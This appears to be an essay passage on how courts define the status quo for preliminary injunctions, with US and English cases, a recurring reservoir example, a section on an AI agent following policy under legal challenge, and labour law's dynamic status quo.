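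In their petition, Clement and colleagues asked the Supreme Court only whether the religious freedom law required the government to allow the tea. In 2006 the eight justices who took part unanimously upheld the injunction. They held that the government carries the same burden of proof at the preliminary stage as at trial, so evenly balanced evidence was not enough. They accepted that the treaty covered hoasca but found the government had not shown a compelling interest in applying it to the church. They did not decide whether the status quo was the worship or the enforcement, or whether orders that alter the status quo need a stricter test.

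### Facts or legal rights

Murphy accused Seymour of letting the parties' legal rights define the status quo. He wanted judges to look at how the parties had behaved, even if a court might later find that behaviour unlawful. His example was a long-term contract that both parties read the same way for years, until one adopts a new reading. A judge who looks at conduct will preserve the shared reading, while one who looks at rights has to guess which reading is correct and might call the new one the status quo even though the parties had never followed it. The judge would then use that guess twice, to estimate who will win and to decide how much the plaintiff must show on the other factors.

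This is a good argument against defining the status quo by legal rights, but Seymour denied doing so and pointed to the fact that the church had been using the tea. Her description of the period before the seizure is arguably more factual than Murphy's, because nobody was then enforcing the drug laws against this church. However, the government generally enforced those laws and would have done so here if it had known about the tea.

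Murphy's position is easier to defend as a claim about shared facts, namely that conduct counts as the status quo if both sides could see it and neither objected. He said the history would have mattered if the government had knowingly allowed the tea for a while and then changed its mind. The worship could then have been the status quo, even though the drug laws and the members' rights would have been the same.

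### Conduct that one side concealed

In his dissent from the earlier panel decision, Murphy had explained the danger of counting concealed conduct. People could secretly break a law until the authorities caught them and then complain that enforcing it would change the status quo.

Seymour accepted that the church had been "somewhat clandestine" but answered that its members firmly believed the law protected them. Murphy found it odd that they would hide something they believed was lawful. That does not seem very odd, since a small religious group might be confident about its rights but doubt that customs officers would agree. Still, however sincere the members were, the government had no chance to object to something it could not see. A state of affairs can be uncontested because everyone accepts it or because one side does not know about it, and only acceptance gives a court much reason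 to return to it.

Murphy's own rule has a gap, however. Suppose the engineers secretly open a gate on 1 March and the farmers discover it on 1 April, when the reservoir is three metres lower. If the judge sets the status quo at the date when everyone knew the facts, the engineers keep the benefit of a month's secret draining. Using the last state that both sides knew about and accepted would instead give the level on 1 March. The choice between these dates did not matter in the church's case, because the government seized the tea when it found out. The older Pennsylvania rule against secretly changed states avoids the gap by using the state before the change.

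It is also unclear how much of a change has to be in the open. In the Missouri case, the attorney general wanted to stop a group of insurance companies from charging more than the state had ordered in 1922. A 1935 settlement had approved higher rates, which were public, but he alleged that the companies had obtained the settlement through secret bribery. Douglas found no "sudden or secret change" and left the higher rates in place until the court could decide whether they were legal. This suggests a change can count as open even if one side may have concealed how it came about.

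### States that may be unlawful

Before trial, a court often does not know whether the state of affairs it would be protecting is illegal, and protecting an illegal one seems wrong. Two Texas cases show how judges have dealt with this problem.

On 18 October 2004, the first day of early voting, two Democratic candidates for the Texas House sued a Republican political committee. They alleged that it had been illegally raising and spending corporate money for four years. Two days later, after a hearing at which nobody presented evidence, a trial judge ordered the committee to stop for fourteen days. He set the next hearing for the day after the election.

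The Texas Supreme Court overturned the order in *In re Newton*. The candidates argued that a court cannot let illegal conduct continue in the name of the status quo. Writing for the court, Hecht (2004) agreed with the principle but did not think a judge should declare conduct illegal after such a brief hearing when the law was unclear. The committee had reported its activities publicly, as the law required, and there was no sign that anyone had challenged them before. The candidates also gave no good reason for waiting until voting had begun. The status quo was therefore the committee's four years of open fundraising.

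Hecht drew on *City of Arlington v. City of Fort Worth*, an earlier Texas appeals court decision. Arlington was discharging sludge from its water treatment into sewers that led to a Fort Worth plant. Fort Worth argued that the cities' agreement had expired, making the discharge illegal, and obtained an injunction to stop it. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that the status quo "cannot be a violation of the law", but whether Arlington was violating the law was the main question for trial. Until then, the court would preserve the cities' position just before the alleged end of the agreement.

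The principle therefore rules out fewer states of affairs than it might seem to. In many lawsuits the only dispute is whether the defendant acted legally, so a judge who applied the principle early would be deciding the case. The principle is more useful when nobody can seriously defend how the present state came about. McConnell noted, for example, that courts normally refuse to transfer land before trial but may return it to someone who lost it through force or fraud.

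The Texas reasoning would probably lead to Murphy's answer in the tea case, but on the narrower ground that the church, unlike the political committee, had kept what it was doing secret. It would not rely on the tea's illegality, because the religious freedom law might have made the church's conduct lawful, and the court could not settle that in advance.

### England's more recent date

English courts give the status quo a smaller role. Their usual approach comes from *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon*, a patent dispute decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Under the test Diplock (1975) set out there, the judge first checks that there is a serious question to try, then considers whether money could make up for each side's losses. If doubt remains, the judge weighs the wider inconvenience of granting or refusing the order. Preserving the status quo is "a counsel of prudence"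 only when other factors seem evenly balanced.

Diplock gave a practical reason for this tie-breaker. Stopping a defendant from starting something new only delays it, but a defendant who has to shut down an established business may need to rebuild it. Ethicon had not yet begun selling its stitches, so an injunction would close no factories and put nobody out of work. Letting sales begin could also have been hard to reverse. The trial might be two or three years away, and by then doctors and patients might have become so used to the product that Cyanamid could not have forced it off the market without damaging its own reputation. The Lords restored the injunction.

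The question of the date came up in *Garden Cottage Foods Ltd v Milk Marketing Board* (Diplock, 1983). Garden Cottage Foods, a company run by a married couple from their home, bought 90% of its bulk butter from the board and sold nearly all its butter to one Dutch customer. The board then appointed four distributors, and the company sued to protect its direct supply. The trial judge refused an interim injunction, partly because he thought money would be an adequate remedy and partly because an order would disrupt the new distributors' business. The Court of Appeal granted the injunction, but the House of Lords reversed that decision.

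In the same case, the Lords defined the status quo as the state of affairs in the period just before the claimant sued. If the claimant then waits unreasonably long before asking for an interim injunction, the period just before that request counts instead. If the latest change is very recent compared with the length of the parties' relationship, the court uses the state of affairs before that change.

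A reservoir that falls by ten centimetres a day shows how much can depend on the choice:

| Date | Event | Water level | When a judge might choose this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The engineers openly start draining | 50.0 m | The draining itself started the dispute |
| 10 April | The farmers first object | 46.0 m | The farmers' earlier silence counts as acceptance |
| 1 June | The farmers sue | 40.8 m | The English rule applies without adjustment |
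| 1 September | The farmers ask for an interim order | 31.6 m | The English rule applies and the delay was unreasonable |

Depending on the date chosen, the farmers could lose more than eighteen metres of water. But if they had shared the reservoir with the engineers for thirty years, an English judge might consider three months of draining too recent to count and use 1 March instead.

The English rule gives claimants a strong reason to hurry. A court may even refuse the injunction if they delay. In *Jump Trading International v Couture*, an employer sought an interim injunction to enforce a ban on working for a competitor. Henderson (2024) reports in *No Interim Injunction To Enforce Covenant Where Unreasonable Delay* that the High Court refused because the employer had delayed, even though the employee had not started the new job. The employer could still have a speedy trial.

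American courts can reach similar results in a different way. The candidates in *In re Newton* waited four years, and their silence was part of the reason the committee's fundraising was uncontested. The English rule is easier to apply in one respect, because the start of a lawsuit is recorded in a way that the exact start of a disagreement is not. It is also more favourable to a defendant who acts early and then goes unchallenged for a while. That seems fair if the claimant knew about the change and did nothing, but much less fair if the defendant hid it.

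### A calm period to return to

The last uncontested status is useful only if there was a time when the parties were not in dispute. Such a time was hard to find in Missouri's fight over insurance rates. The state ordered lower rates in October 1922, and the companies fought the order until 1929. They lost and almost immediately announced an increase, which led to more litigation and then to the disputed settlement. When the attorney general asked the court in 1943 to return to the last uncontested rates, he meant the level ordered in 1922, but the companies had contested that level for years. Douglas refused to go back two decades and preserved the rates the companies were then charging.

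Even a period without disputes may show only that nobody was able to object. Farmers might not know that their water level is falling, or they might know but be unable to afford a lawyer. The whales in the Navy's training waters could not have objected. McConnell's claim that both parties tacitly consented is most convincing when both understood the arrangement and could realistically have challenged it.

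Keeping an earlier arrangement in force can also be a considerable burden. In the 2020 English case *Watson's Dairies v A G Lambert & Partners & Ors*, a dairy obtained an order stopping farmers from selling their milk elsewhere. The judge accepted that the order in a sense maintained the status quo, but still regarded it as mandatory because it tied the farmers to a contract they said they were entitled to leave.

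A designer who gives an AI agent a fixed baseline from an earlier date would face these problems too. The agent might start work during a long argument about the reservoir in which the farmers and the engineers each accept a different year as normal. Records of complaints could help, but an agent that always treated a lack of complaints as consent would protect whatever people hadn't noticed.

Finding the last uncontested date also does not settle what to preserve from it. Suppose the farmers and the engineers had both accepted a fall of ten centimetres a day for a year before they quarrelled. The judge could identify the date and still not know whether to hold the water at that day's level or let it keep falling.

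## When the disputed change is a new law or policy

Preserving the last uncontested status works well when the parties got along until one of them did something new, but the rule fits a new law badly. Both sides can plausibly claim to be defending the status quo. The dispute usually begins with the law itself, so the rule requires going back to the time before it passed, and a judge who does that suspends a choice made by elected representatives. But if the judge leaves the law in force, the government may spend years enforcing something unconstitutional.

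*Labrador v. Poe* (Supreme Court, 2024) concerned an Idaho law that banned gender-transition treatments for minors, from puberty blockers to surgery. The ban was due to start on 1 January 2024. Two children and their parents sued to keep access to puberty blockers and estrogen, and on 26 December 2023 a federal trial judge barred the state from enforcing any part of the law against anyone. In April 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed that order so that the two children could continue their treatment, but Idaho could enforce the law against everyone else during its appeal.

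The treatments were still legal in Idaho on 26 December, the day of the trial judge's order, but a ban was due to take effect six days later. Choosing that day as the baseline date would therefore not have settled what to preserve. A fixed baseline would have kept the treatments legal, while a moving baseline would have allowed the ban.

### Kavanaugh's four candidates

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result and wrote separately to explain how the Court handles emergency requests about new laws, a term he used to include regulations and executive policies. He accepted that one might reasonably want the Court simply to preserve the status quo, but he listed four things this could mean. Applied to Idaho, they come out as follows:

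| Kavanaugh's candidate | What it would have meant in Idaho |
|---|---|
| Before the law's enactment | Minors can have the treatments |
| After enactment but before any injunction | The ban starts on 1 January |
| After the trial court's ruling | Idaho cannot enforce the law |
| After the appeals court's ruling | Idaho cannot enforce the law, because the appeals court left the injunction alone |

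Three of the four favour the families, but the last two do so only because lower courts had already sided with the families. If the trial judge had refused the injunction and the appeals court had agreed, those two would have favoured Idaho.

Kavanaugh thought each definition was defensible but saw "no sound or principled reason to pick one over another" for every case about a new law. He added that agreeing on a definition would not help much. If courts always preserved the world before enactment, opponents could block a plainly constitutional law for the length of a lawsuit, which he put at one to three years or more. If they always preserved the world after enactment, a plainly unconstitutional law would stay in force just as long.

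The second argument is stronger, since it would hold even if every judge used the same definition. But it only works against a rule that courts apply without exception. His examples are laws that are plainly valid or plainly invalid, and a judge could make an exception for those while still using the status quo as a starting point in doubtful cases.

A month earlier, in *United States v. Texas*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2024) had called the status quo a "tricky metric" because courts had "no settled way" of defining it. Texas had passed a law that let the state arrest people who crossed the border unlawfully and order them back to Mexico. A trial judge blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, then issued an administrative stay, which briefly suspended the judge's order while the court considered whether to suspend it for longer. The Supreme Court left the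 stay in place.

Barrett asked whether the status quo meant conditions on the day before Texas enacted the law, the day before the lawsuit, or the day Texas's appeal reached the Fifth Circuit. She cited appeals court decisions that used the state of affairs before the challenged law and others that used the one before any judge intervened. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had issued decisions of both kinds. She also denied that an administrative stay is neutral just because it is short. In her view, a court that issues one has made a quick judgment about which mistake would do more harm.

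Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the status quo was clear. For more than a century the federal government had controlled who could enter the country and who had to leave, and the Texas law upset that arrangement. Her view avoids some arguments about dates, because any day in the century before the law gives the same answer. But it assumes that the status quo is the situation before the law, which Barrett considered unsettled.

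The law took effect on a Tuesday afternoon, when the Supreme Court declined to interfere. The Fifth Circuit had put it back on hold by 10:44 that night, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck.

### A weekend in Utah

Even a short gap between orders can create a new state of affairs. One Friday in December 2013, Judge Robert Shelby struck down Utah's ban on same-sex marriage and did not suspend his ruling while the state appealed. County clerks began issuing licences. Law professor Josh Blackman writes in *The Sequel to Doe v. Mills*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that same-sex marriage was the "new normal" by Monday, and that Shelby reasoned a stay would alter the status quo because it would stop the clerks from issuing licences, as they were now doing.

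Blackman and his co-author Howard Wasserman think this misunderstands stays, whose purpose is to suspend the court's own change. A stay would have changed things on Monday only because the court had changed them on Friday. Until then, the status quo had been the same for a century.

They have a good point about who caused the change. If a judge's own order could become the status quo over a weekend, any judge could protect a ruling from suspension by waiting a few days to consider the request. But Shelby was right that a stay would have had different effects by Monday. On Friday it would have kept couples waiting. By Monday some had married, and a stay would have left them unsure whether their marriages counted. The earlier date may still have been the better baseline, but returning to it would have done more harm by then.

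"Status quo" can also refer to the legal status of a court order, whatever is happening outside the court. In September 2026 the Supreme Court suspended a trial judge's order in a dispute over Missouri's congressional map. Vladeck (2026) explained in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays* that the status quo was now for that order to "remain frozen". In practice, this meant Missouri would use its 2022 map, as the state's own supreme court had required.

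### What judges could use instead

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited trial judges' power to block a policy for people who have not sued. Kavanaugh again wrote separately, this time about the "interim legal status" of major new laws and executive actions, meaning whether the government may enforce them in the years before a final decision. He thought this status should often be the same nationwide and that the Supreme Court would often have to decide it. Trial judges would decide it only for the "interim before the interim", generally the few weeks until the Supreme Court could act.

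This wording makes it clearer than "preserving the status quo" does that a court is choosing which rule will apply for several years, but it gives the court no guidance on how to choose.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's CASA Concurrence Moves Away From Abstractions About The Shadow Docket*, Blackman proposes that courts treat statutes and executive actions differently. If a judge blocked a statute, an automatic stay of that order would let the statute take effect. Blocked executive actions would get no such stay, and the presumption would favour the state of affairs before the action. His reason is that legislators have voted for a statute, while presidents often act alone because the democratic process has not supported the change.

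Justice Neil Gorsuch had supported enacted laws with a different argument in *Labrador*, relying on earlier opinions that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out its statutes. One was a 2012 opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, who has also argued for the opposite baseline. In a 2021 dissent that Sotomayor quoted in the Texas case, he wanted to preserve the state of affairs "before the law went into effect". The two opinions are compatible because injury to the state is only one factor a court weighs. However, counting a law's suspension as an injury already means taking the world with the law in force as the baseline.

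Blackman's rule would be easy to apply to most statutes, and it would stop opponents from delaying a law for several years just by finding a sympathetic trial judge. But Kavanaugh's objection applies to it, because an automatic stay would also put plainly unconstitutional statutes into effect.

The other half of the rule works poorly when one executive action replaces another. If one president creates a programme by order and the next ends it by order, Congress has voted for neither, and the presumption protects whichever came first. Congress also sometimes passes a statute that lets an official create and end a policy, which gives an executive action ending that policy some democratic backing.

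When both sides face serious irreparable harm, Kavanaugh called looking mainly at who is likely to win the "best and fairest way" to decide. Posner's formula reduces to the same test when the two harms are equal, so Kavanaugh's approach works best when a court cannot tell which harm is worse. Blackman thinks courts are often in that position. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's Concurrence in Labrador v. Poe*, he admits that he usually skims the part of an injunction request about irreparable harm because it is so formulaic.

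Bray objects to using interim orders to speed up the decision on the merits. Kavanaugh himself acknowledged that the justices have to assess hard questions quickly, with few lower court opinions to help them, and that anything they write may have a "lock-in effect" on the judges who hear the case later.

An early decision can also settle the final outcome. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, a federal programme to cut emissions from power stations. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had cast the fifth vote, died four days later. The plan never took effect, though Blackman thinks it probably would have if the request to suspend it had reached the Court slightly later.

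*Trump v. California* (2026) shows how the merits can decide a request to suspend a ruling. President Trump had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens for the states and told the Postal Service to propose new rules for ballot envelopes. Several states sued, and a trial judge blocked those parts of the order for the midterm elections. On 24 August the Supreme Court suspended that ruling. It said the most critical factors were likely success and likely irreparable harm, and found that the government would probably win because the order had not yet injured the states.

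But the government may be "likely to win" simply because the plaintiff is probably the wrong person to sue or has sued too early. Kavanaugh recommended looking at the merits partly so that plainly illegal policies would not stay in force for years. An illegal policy could still stay in force if the government's best argument is that the court cannot hear the case.

### Nineteen months without protection

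Congress created temporary protected status in 1990 to shield migrants from deportation to countries suffering natural disasters or civil unrest. The Biden administration extended it to more Venezuelans in 2023, and the Trump administration ended that extension in 2025. A trial judge in California ruled against the government twice, and the Supreme Court suspended both rulings. In October 2026, the second suspension was about to end, which would have allowed the judge's ruling to restore the protections. That month, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit because of a new decision, *Mullin v. Doe*, that sharply limited such challenges.

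In November 2026, Solicitor General D. John Sauer asked the Supreme Court for another stay on behalf of the federal government. In his *Application to Stay the Judgment*, he argued that the government had sought a stay in a lower court to maintain the "nineteen-month status quo". Over that period the government had cancelled work permits and detained thousands of people. He warned that restoring the protections could force it to release about 1,800 detainees immediately and would prevent it from carrying out up to 332 removal orders.

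The migrants could answer that the relevant status quo was the protection they held before the government ended it. An opponent of the 2023 extension could go back further, to the time before those migrants had protection. Blackman's presumption would favour the protection only because the lawsuit challenges the second executive action, which ended it. If someone had sued over the extension in 2023, the same presumption would have counted against the protection.

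Sauer also relied on a state of affairs that existed because of temporary orders, much as Shelby did in Utah. The disruption he described was real, but much of it could have been avoided by keeping the protections in place during the case. The nineteen months were also not fully settled, since by the dates in his application, the trial judge's rulings stood for seven weeks in the spring of 2025 and four weeks that autumn before the Supreme Court suspended them. His argument from *Mullin v. Doe* was stronger because it did not depend on how long anything had lasted.

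Hours after he filed, the Ninth Circuit agreed to keep the protections suspended until seven days after its full ruling, according to ABC News' *Appeals court grants Trump request to halt order restoring Venezuelan TPS* (2026). The government could keep detaining and deporting people until then.

### The half-built ballroom

In late 2025 the government demolished the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom with a military installation underneath. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a private body chartered by Congress, sued in December. On 31 March 2026 a trial judge ordered the government to stop construction above ground, with exceptions for safety and security. An appeals court suspended that order on 17 April while it considered the case. In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (Millett and Garcia, 2026), the court upheld the order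 on 7 August but kept it suspended for two more weeks so that the government could ask the Supreme Court to intervene. The suspension allowed construction to continue for eighteen weeks in total.

By August there were several things that a court might preserve:

| State or course of events | What preserving it would require |
|---|---|
| The old East Wing, as it stood before October 2025 | Rebuilding it |
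| The site with nothing above ground, as in March 2026 | Taking the new structure down |
| The half-built structure, as in August 2026 | Stopping work |
| Construction as it was proceeding in August 2026 | Letting work continue |

The Trust requested an injunction to stop the new construction, not to rebuild the old wing. The Trust's lawyers, Heuer, Casassa and colleagues (2026), write in *Opposition to Petitioners' Application for a Stay* that work above ground had not begun when the trial judge ruled. An order to stop would have kept the site bare at that point, but by August it would have left an unfinished structure about seventy feet tall. The injunction still targeted the same construction, but the state it would preserve had changed.

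The lawyers presented this as a dispute about harm. Heuer and colleagues accused the government of trying to "outrun judicial review" with a crew of 250 working twenty hours a day, and cited its own statement that the finished building would be "virtually impossible to deconstruct". The National Trust for Historic Preservation (2026) complained that the builders planned to add a million pounds of steel reinforcement and 3,000 cubic yards of concrete in one week, before the stay ran out. Sauer (2026), in *Reply in Support of Application for Stay*, replied that the government was building quickly because of threats to the president's safety, and that months of administrative stays had allowed it to build. He warned that stopping would leave an unstable structure on the White House grounds.

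The Trust measured harm against the site without a ballroom, while the government measured it against a project already on its way to completion. As construction advanced, the Trust could argue that the project was becoming less likely ever to be undone, and the government could argue that stopping halfway was becoming more dangerous.

On 31 August, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) to let construction of the White House ballroom continue. The majority reasoned mainly that the Trust probably could not sue, because the one member it relied on objected only to how the building would look. The majority did not decide whether the project was legal, but it gave weight to the government's evidence about security and to the risk of freezing a "partially completed superstructure". Roberts and three other justices dissented, arguing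 that the construction was likely unlawful and that the Trust could probably sue. The decision "all but guarantees" a substantially complete building before the litigation ends, according to ABC News' *SCOTUS greenlights White House ballroom construction* (2026). Roll Call's *Supreme Court rules ballroom construction can continue* (2026) also predicted that much of the work would be finished by then.

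The old rule against racing the law doesn't fit this case perfectly, because the government built openly and with a court's permission. But that permission was temporary, and the work done under it created one of the harms that later counted against stopping. A court could discourage this by giving less weight to harms a party creates while relying on a temporary stay. That would not have answered the government's security arguments, which did not depend on how much it had already built.

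Brooks's formula shows how strongly reversibility favoured the Trust. Suppose all the effects of continuing construction would be permanent, but only a tenth of the effects of pausing it would be. The injunction would then be justified if the Trust had more than about a 9% chance of winning. The majority may have thought the Trust's chance was lower, and it also considered the size of the security risks, which the formula leaves out.

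### An agent told to follow current policy

None of these opinions discusses AI agents, so the lessons here are inferences. Suppose an agent runs the reservoir under a rule that keeps the water above forty metres, and it has been told to "respect current policy". A new director lowers the minimum to thirty metres, effective 1 June. The farmers sue, and on 28 May a judge blocks the change. On 3 June an appeals court suspends the judge's order.

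The agent could read "current" in its instructions in at least three ways. If it means the policy on the day the agent received them, or the last policy that nobody contested, the minimum stays at forty. If it means the rule legally in force when the agent acts, the minimum falls to thirty on 3 June.

The third reading is usually the most sensible, because it leaves the choice of policy to the people and courts with authority over it. It requires the agent to check which rule is in force before each important action, since a rule can take effect in the afternoon and be on hold again by night. The agent would also need to know about stays, because if it saw only the judge's order of 28 May, it would keep enforcing a minimum that the appeals court had removed.

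Following the rule in force can still cause trouble if the agent works quickly. It might release ten metres of water within days of the appeals court's order, and the farmers could then win their case after the water was gone. While a policy is under challenge, the agent could prefer steps that a later order can reverse, and ask a named official before taking irreversible ones. For example, it might prepare the gates and lower the water only as far as the next stage of the repair requires.

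This caution needs limits. If the agent slowed down whenever somebody filed a lawsuit, any opponent of a policy could get something like an injunction without persuading a judge. The official would therefore have to decide how long the agent may wait and what counts as irreversible.

The agent should not copy Kavanaugh's method by working out which policy is likely to survive in court and following that one. A judge has the authority to set the interim rule based on such a prediction, and the losing side can appeal. An agent that did the same would be overruling the director or the court based on its own forecast, even if the forecast proved right.

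## When the thing protected was already changing

A judge who has settled on a date, or on the policy in force that day, may find that an activity was under way then, such as railroads exchanging freight every day or an employer raising wages every January. If the judge freezes things as they stood, the freight and the raises stop, and the people who counted on them will complain that the court has changed their position. Protecting the activity instead means requiring someone to continue it, and the court needs good reason to think the pattern was real.

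### Rest and action

William Howard Taft drew the basic distinction in 1893, as a federal judge. The Toledo, Ann Arbor & North Michigan Railway employed locomotive engineers from outside the engineers' brotherhood. According to the complaint before the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Northern Ohio, connecting railways threatened to stop exchanging freight with it because their own engineers, who were members, would refuse to haul the cars. Taft wrote that a judge can generally preserve the status quo by forbidding something. But sometimes the status quo is "a condition not of rest, but of action", and rest would cause the irreparable harm, so the court has to order someone to act.

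Even so, an order in the dispute was worded as a prohibition. Ricks writes in *Toledo, A. A. & N. M. Ry. Co. v. Pennsylvania Co* that the Toledo line wanted the court to stop the other companies from refusing it the facilities they gave everyone else. A company could obey such an order only by taking the freight. *Chicago, B. & Q. Ry. Co. v. Burlington, C. R. & N* had taken the same approach in 1888. In that case, the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of Iowa said that federal courts would order a railway to accept a connecting line's traffic if the harm from refusing was continuing, and that a strike was no defence. Besides habit, the judges could also rely on state and federal law, which required railways to accept each other's traffic.

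Starr (1984) returned to Taft's distinction in *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed*, a D.C. Circuit case. On 4 April 1975 a Lockheed military transport left Saigon carrying Vietnamese orphans. Its cargo doors fell off, the cabin lost its oxygen and the pilot crash-landed. Of the 152 orphans in the troop compartment, 149 survived, but a lawsuit alleged that the accident had left them with a neurological disorder. Nine years later, about forty survivors adopted by French families were still waiting for a final decision. Experts on both sides agreed that most of the children needed thorough examinations soon for treatment to help. The trial judge ordered Lockheed to pay $450,000 into a fund for the examinations, and the appeals court upheld the order.

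Lockheed argued that a court can never make a defendant hand over money before trial when money is what the case is about. Starr replied that Lockheed was already liable for the cost of the examinations, so only the amount was undecided. He thought it fairer for Lockheed to risk paying too much than for the children to risk getting the money too late to help them. In a footnote he added that Lockheed's rule assumed the status quo would stay unchanged until trial. He wrote that the status quo was a "condition of action" if the children would suffer irreparable injury without the examinations.

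This stretches Taft's phrase. The railways had been exchanging freight, and the court wanted them to continue. Lockheed had not been paying for examinations, apart from an advance of $5,000 a child under an earlier agreement. The children's health was changing, and a judge who preserved that trajectory would have let some of them get worse. So a "condition of action" can be an activity that the court should keep going or a decline that it should interrupt. At the reservoir, the activity would be a daily release of water that farmers depend on, and the decline would be a leak. The judge may have to order somebody to act in both cases, but the phrase does not help the judge tell them apart.

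In the Tenth Circuit's sacramental tea case, Judge Murphy cited Starr's footnote as support for separating whether an order requires action from whether it changes the status quo. He wrote that an order to act can preserve the status quo and a prohibition can alter it. He still wanted courts to be wary of any order to act, because they may have to supervise it. Making sure that someone releases the right amount of water every day, for example, takes much more work than forbidding them to open a gate. The Lockheed fund needed close supervision. The children's guardian had to submit a voucher for each expense, Lockheed could respond before any money left the fund, and a panel of experts decided which further tests a child should have.

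### Raises during bargaining

US labour law has the fullest legal treatment of changing conditions. The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over pay and working conditions, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board, enforces it. The employer may not change either on its own during bargaining.

This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al* (1962). According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, the union complained that during negotiations the company gave merit raises in October 1956 and January 1957, announced a new sick-leave policy in March, and then introduced a system of automatic raises. The Court held that the company had violated its duty to bargain. An employer that sets wages alone while they are under negotiation, even by raising them, leaves the union with nothing to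 negotiate. The Court called this a "circumvention of the duty to negotiate".

The Court left room for an exception for raises that follow the company's "long-standing practice" and so merely continue the status quo. The merit raises in *Katz* did not qualify. The company had used a good deal of discretion in awarding them, so the union could not tell whether the company was departing from its usual practice.

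The exception can become an obligation. The law firm Foley & Lardner gives the example of an employer that has raised everyone's pay each 1 January. If that date falls during negotiations, the employer has to give the raise under what labour lawyers call the "dynamic status quo", because withholding it would change the practice. The static view would keep the wage as it was.

Courts have had to decide how established a practice must be before an employer must continue it. Beam (2016), in *The Finley Hospital v. National Labor Relations Board*, contrasts two earlier appeals court decisions. Litton Microwave had given merit raises every January or February since its plant opened in 1977, then decided in 1981 to give none. The court held that the company should have kept giving them while it bargained. Phelps Dodge, a mining company, had paid eight bonuses to various employees between 1985 and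 1989. Those bonuses did not oblige it to continue, because a practice has to be so fixed and long-lasting that employees can reasonably expect the money as part of their pay.

Merit raises are more complicated because the employer decides who deserves how much. If it stops the raises, it breaks the pattern, but if it keeps setting the amounts alone, it does what the employer in *Katz* did. Under the Litton case, the employer must "maintain the general outline of the program". In practice, it keeps the fixed part of the pattern, such as the month when raises are due, and bargains over the rest.

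### One raise or a series

The argument over the dynamic status quo was sharpest in a case with almost no history. Finley Hospital, in Iowa, signed its first contract with its nurses' union, a one-year agreement, on 20 June 2005. One clause provided that "for the duration of this Agreement" each nurse would get a 3% raise on the anniversary of their start date. The two sides never discussed what would happen to the raises if the contract ran out before they agreed on another. When it ran out, the hospital told the nurses they would get no more raises until they had a new contract.

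In *The Finley Hospital and Service Employees International Union, Local 199* (2015), Pearce and McFerran, with Johnson dissenting, ruled for the Labor Board that the hospital must resume the annual raises and repay what the nurses had lost, with interest. They accepted that the contract no longer required raises. But under US labour law, the employer has a statutory duty to maintain most conditions in an expired contract until the parties sign a new one or reach a deadlock. A union can give up that protection only in clear and unmistakable terms. The majority thought the words "for the duration of this Agreement" limited the promise in the contract but did not permit the hospital to stop the raises afterwards.

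They also argued from fairness. A union usually wins a raise by conceding something else. The employer still benefits from those concessions after the contract expires, so it should not be able to drop the raise it gave in return. On this view, the status quo is the whole bargain, and freezing one part while the others continue would change it.

Johnson dissented. He thought the majority should have established that a status quo of annual raises existed before asking whether the union had given it up. He repeated an example from Brian Hayes, an earlier Board member. A worker earns $10 an hour, and her union wins a 30-cent raise in a one-year contract. Her pay changes once, to $10.30, and her employer has to maintain that wage when the contract expires.

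Johnson also asked what would happen if the contract had cut wages. He thought the majority's logic would allow the employer to make the same cut every year, and perhaps require it to. A single increase in employees' health insurance contributions would also recur. He warned that negotiators would have to allow for speculative "trajectories" and that future Boards would find whichever trajectory they liked.

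The Eighth Circuit agreed with him, again two to one. Beam read the clause as promising each nurse one raise on one day, and held that the duty to give it was inseparable from the one-year limit. A single raise was clearly too little to establish a practice. The status quo was therefore the salary at expiry, and the hospital had preserved it.

Judge Diana Murphy, not the Murphy of the tea case, dissented. She thought the clause was a contract term like any other, so the statute extended it. Her argument has some force. The hospital had promised everything in the contract, including the basic wage, for only a year, yet both sides accepted that it could not cut the wage when the year ended. It is not obvious why the expiry date should end the raise but not the wage.

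The difference is probably that continuing a raise takes more guesswork than continuing a wage. An employer continues a wage by paying the same amount again. To continue a raise that has happened only once, somebody has to decide whether it was the first of a series or a one-off adjustment, and a single step from 100 to 103 fits both equally well. The contract could have settled this but didn't, and the Board majority declined to rely on raises from before the contract, which left no earlier pattern to consult. On those facts, Beam's conclusion seems safer. If the hospital had given 3% every year for a decade, the same clause would look like it described an existing practice.

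### What three years are worth

Suppose a nurse earns 100 when the contract expires and the negotiations last three years. Under the static view the wage stays at 100. Under the dynamic view it grows by 3% a year, so after *n* raises it is

*100 × 1.03<sup>n</sup>*

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| At expiry | 100 | 100 |
| After the first anniversary | 100 | 103.0 |
| After the second | 100 | 106.1 |
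| After the third | 100 | 109.3 |

The gap after the third anniversary is slightly more than three times 3, because each raise applies to a wage that earlier raises have already increased. If the nurse stays for a year after the third raise, the three raises will have added about 18 in pay, or roughly two months' wages.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to Johnson's pay cut. If the wage fell by 3% a year for three years, it would drop from 100 to about 91.3, and a union that had supported the dynamic view for raises would want the static view for cuts. A consistent rule has to cover both cases. Protecting only the trajectories that favour workers would be a wage policy rather than a way of preserving the status quo.

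Inflation makes it harder to say which wage is staying the same. If prices also rise by 3% a year, then after three years a frozen wage of 100 will buy only what 91.5 bought at the start, while the wage that grows to 109.3 will buy exactly what it did before. Under the static view, the number on the payslip therefore stays fixed while the nurse's standard of living falls. As with the spinning fan from the AI literature, whether the nurse's pay is changing depends on what one measures.

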